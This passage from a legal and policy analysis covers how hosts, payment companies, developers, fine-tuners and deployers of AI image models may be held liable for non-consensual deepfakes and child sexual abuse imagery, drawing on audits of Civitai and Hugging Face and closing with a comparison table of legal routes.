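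Civitai did much better at screening for CSAM. The researchers found no models on the site designed for photorealistic pictures of minors, and the company reported that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for CSAM. This makes it harder for Civitai to argue that it could not have screened for deepfakes of adults.

Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, after new regulations and pressure from payment companies, one of which stopped serving it. Payment companies face legal risk too. In July 2026, a federal judge ruled that Visa must face claims that it profited from CSAM on Pornhub (McGrady, 2026, *Court*). Visa had already failed to get out of the same litigation in 2022. A card company can act within days and without proof of a crime, which makes it effective against abuse. But it can also drive out lawful adult work, and the people affected have little chance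 to appeal.

The ban moved part of the problem to Hugging Face. Users saved more than 5,000 of the forbidden models and uploaded them there, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported. Hugging Face's rules prohibited sexual content without consent, yet some of the models stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them. The company told Transformer, for *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, that its team is always looking for content that breaks its guidelines, and invited people to report it.

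In the United States, Section 230 probably protects a site that stores other people's model files, much as it protected Apple's storage of other people's pictures. EU law protects hosts less. A precise notice can give a host knowledge of illegal content, and a host that takes five months to respond has not acted promptly. The host could still argue that a model of a woman's face is not illegal in itself, because people can also use it to make innocent pictures, but that argument fails for a model built to produce CSAM.

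Hugging Face stores model files and also runs tools, called Spaces, on its cloud for visitors to use in a browser. *Unmoderated by Design* (AI Forensics, 2026) tested the nine models behind the most prominent image-editing Spaces by asking them to undress a woman in an AI-generated picture, and seven did so. Only 3 percent of the tools in the audit had any moderation, according to *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026).

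AI Forensics also set up its own Space, which recorded requests without generating anything. It received 1,081 requests in a week, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*. Of these, 73 percent were sexual, and 6.7 percent of the sexual requests, or about 53, targeted a minor. A single tool may not be typical of the site, but after these results Hugging Face can hardly call such misuse unforeseeable.

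Running the tools weakens Hugging Face's claim to be a mere host, because the pictures are generated on its cloud. It could compare itself to a company that rents out servers, since outsiders supply the tools, but an ordinary server company doesn't categorize its customers' tools and rank them for visitors. Screening also looks feasible. In August, AI Forensics built a prototype that automatically finds Spaces able to make non-consensual intimate images. A host could run such a test with synthetic pictures of adults, which avoids most of the legal risk of testing for CSAM directly.

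Governments have started to apply pressure too. On 30 July, two days after the audit came out, Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee, wrote to Hugging Face to ask what review it had applied before such tools became public. The letter, which the committee published (Joint Economic Committee, 2026), is not an order. In Britain, sites where users share models can fall under the Online Safety Act, and Civitai blocked British users in July 2025, citing the burden of complying.

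The EU's ban is too new to judge. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that most of the biggest nudification sites were still accessible in at least two EU countries on the day the ban took effect. This doesn't prove that the sites were breaking the law, because outsiders could not verify their safeguards.

### Which route fits which party

In each row of the table, a user has made a sexual image of a real child with what the party listed supplied. The fine-tuner adapted a model to make such images, while the other parties supplied general-purpose tools with mediocre safeguards. "Likely" means the route would probably succeed or apply in at least one of the countries discussed, assuming the relevant law is in force. "Possible" means the answer depends on disputed facts or untested law.

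| | Accessory crime | Generator offence | Damages | Capability ban | Duty of care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of a hosted model | Possible: it can see requests, but prosecutors must prove intent | Unlikely: it built the model for general use | Possible: its servers make the picture, but courts have yet to rule | Likely: Minnesota requires no fault, and the EU expects adequate safeguards | Likely: Australia covers high-risk generators |
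| Open-weight developer | Unlikely: it is remote from the user, though German courts may infer intent if safeguards are missing | Unlikely: it built the model for general use | Possible: misuse was foreseeable, but others came in between | Possible: it depends on whether bare weights count as a system | Unlikely: most image models are below the EU's threshold |
| Fine-tuner | Likely: the model's purpose shows intent | Likely: this is the conduct the offence targets | Likely: fault is clear, though the person may be anonymous or unable to pay | Likely: the EU bans systems intended for CSAM | Unlikely: an individual rarely runs a regulated service |
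| Host | Possible: if it knowingly leaves an abuse model online | Possible: it loses its British defence if it knows and doesn't act promptly | Unlikely: Section 230 probably protects stored files in the US | Possible: if it runs the tool as well as storing it | Likely: Britain covers sites where users share content, and Australia covers model platforms |
| Deployer | Possible: it can see requests, but prosecutors must prove intent | Unlikely: unless it adapted the tool for abuse images | Possible: it accepted the child's photograph and returned the picture | Likely: it offers the system to the public | Likely: Australia covers high-risk generators, and Britain covers services where users share the results |
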